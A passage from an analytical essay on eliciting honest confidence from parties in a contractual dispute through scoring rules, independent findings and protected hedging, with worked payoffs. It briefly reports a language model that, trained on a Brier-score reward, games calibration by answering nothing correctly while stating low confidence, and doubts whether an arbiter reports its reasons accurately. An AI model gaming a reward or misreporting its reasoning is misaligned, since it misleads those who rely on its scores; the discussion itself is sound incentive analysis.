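The party with the higher charge could instead pay the other the difference. This costs the operator nothing, and a party that files a frivolous claim makes no profit if both sides are equally frank about the claim's weakness. If Alder and Birch both state 60%, the loser pays the winner $25,000 when F is $125,000, and $5,000 when F is $25,000. Each party still has an incentive to state its confidence honestly, because neither can influence the other's charge. However, the payment adds a bet to the lawsuit. Both sides expect to profit from the bet, since each thinks it is 60%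 likely to be right, but a small contractor may be unable to afford losing it.

### Who decides whether a claim was true

Scoring rules have a deeper flaw in this setting. Somebody has to decide whether the claim proved true, and if the same arbiter does it, parties have a reason to predict the arbiter instead of reporting what they believe. Suppose the arbiter finds for Alder half the time when Alder states 60%, and each extra point of stated certainty adds a quarter of a point to that chance, as before. The chance of a favorable finding is then r = 0.35 + 0.25m, and Alder chooses m to maximize

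Sr − F[r(1 − m)² + (1 − r)m²]

With F at $125,000, Alder does best by stating 55%. Alder's credence does not appear in the expression, so it would state 55% whether it thought its claim 60% or 95% likely to be true. This happens because its payoff depends on a finding that its own statement influences.

As with monitoring, the operator therefore needs findings from someone who has not read the briefs. If it can afford these in only one case out of ten, F has to rise from $25,000 to $250,000 in those cases to give the same incentive. Few parties to a $50,000 dispute would accept that risk. And even an independent expert can offer only an opinion on what the crew would have done if the drawings had arrived on time, which is the question that matters most here.

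A single probability also leaves out part of what an honest party knows. Burns (2025) similarly argues in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that the usual measures for scoring language models don't distinguish doubt that leans toward a wrong answer from doubt that leans toward "I don't know". Alder might be 60% sure because it suspects the weather, or because the records for that week are missing. The arbiter can't tell which from the number alone, so it doesn't know whether to investigate the weather or ask for the records.

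A scoring rule is more promising for facts that will become known anyway, such as the final cost of repairs still under way, because the actual outcome, rather than an arbiter, determines the score.

### Protecting qualified statements

The operator can also instruct the arbiter not to count a hedge against the party that wrote it. The instruction should list the protected wording, such as "probably", standard phrases like "to the best of our knowledge" and experts' ranges, because a general call for fairness does not specify what is protected. Birch should be able to argue that "even Alder admits it is not certain" only if it can point to a fact that Alder concedes.

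So that a reviewer can check this protection, the draft award should list every qualification that counted against a party, along with the fact the party conceded by making it. The reviewer can then strike out any that conceded nothing. This takes little work, but it depends on the arbiter reporting its reasons accurately, which the hiring experiment gives some reason to doubt.

Some designers go further and give credit for doubt. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about legal documents, ranks "honesty about uncertainty" fourth of the five criteria in its judge's instructions. An answer that correctly flags missing context beats one that confidently invents the facts, so the judge has to know what is missing. By contrast, Yin and colleagues tested a warning to ignore confidence, whether high or low.

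If the arbiter rewards hedging for its own sake, parties will state less confidence than they have. In the one-party formula, b becomes negative; with b at −0.125 and k at $31,250, Alder would state 50% while believing 60%. This strategic understatement misleads the arbiter as much as exaggeration does, and parties could produce it effortlessly with drafting tools.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar, extreme case from training a language model. Before training, the model answered about 9% of the questions correctly and was badly overconfident. After training on the Brier score alone, its confidence was off by only about 5 percentage points on average, but it answered no questions correctly. A model that is always wrong can still score very well on calibration if it reports very low confidence in its answers.

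Claimants could understate their confidence only so far, because a claimant that states 50% has not claimed to meet the burden of proof. They would more likely add phrases that sound humble but concede nothing. Respondents could understate their confidence further, because a respondent can win by leaving the question in doubt. A test for overcorrection should therefore add empty hedges to one party's file, both when it is the claimant and when it is the respondent, and check that its chance of winning does not change.
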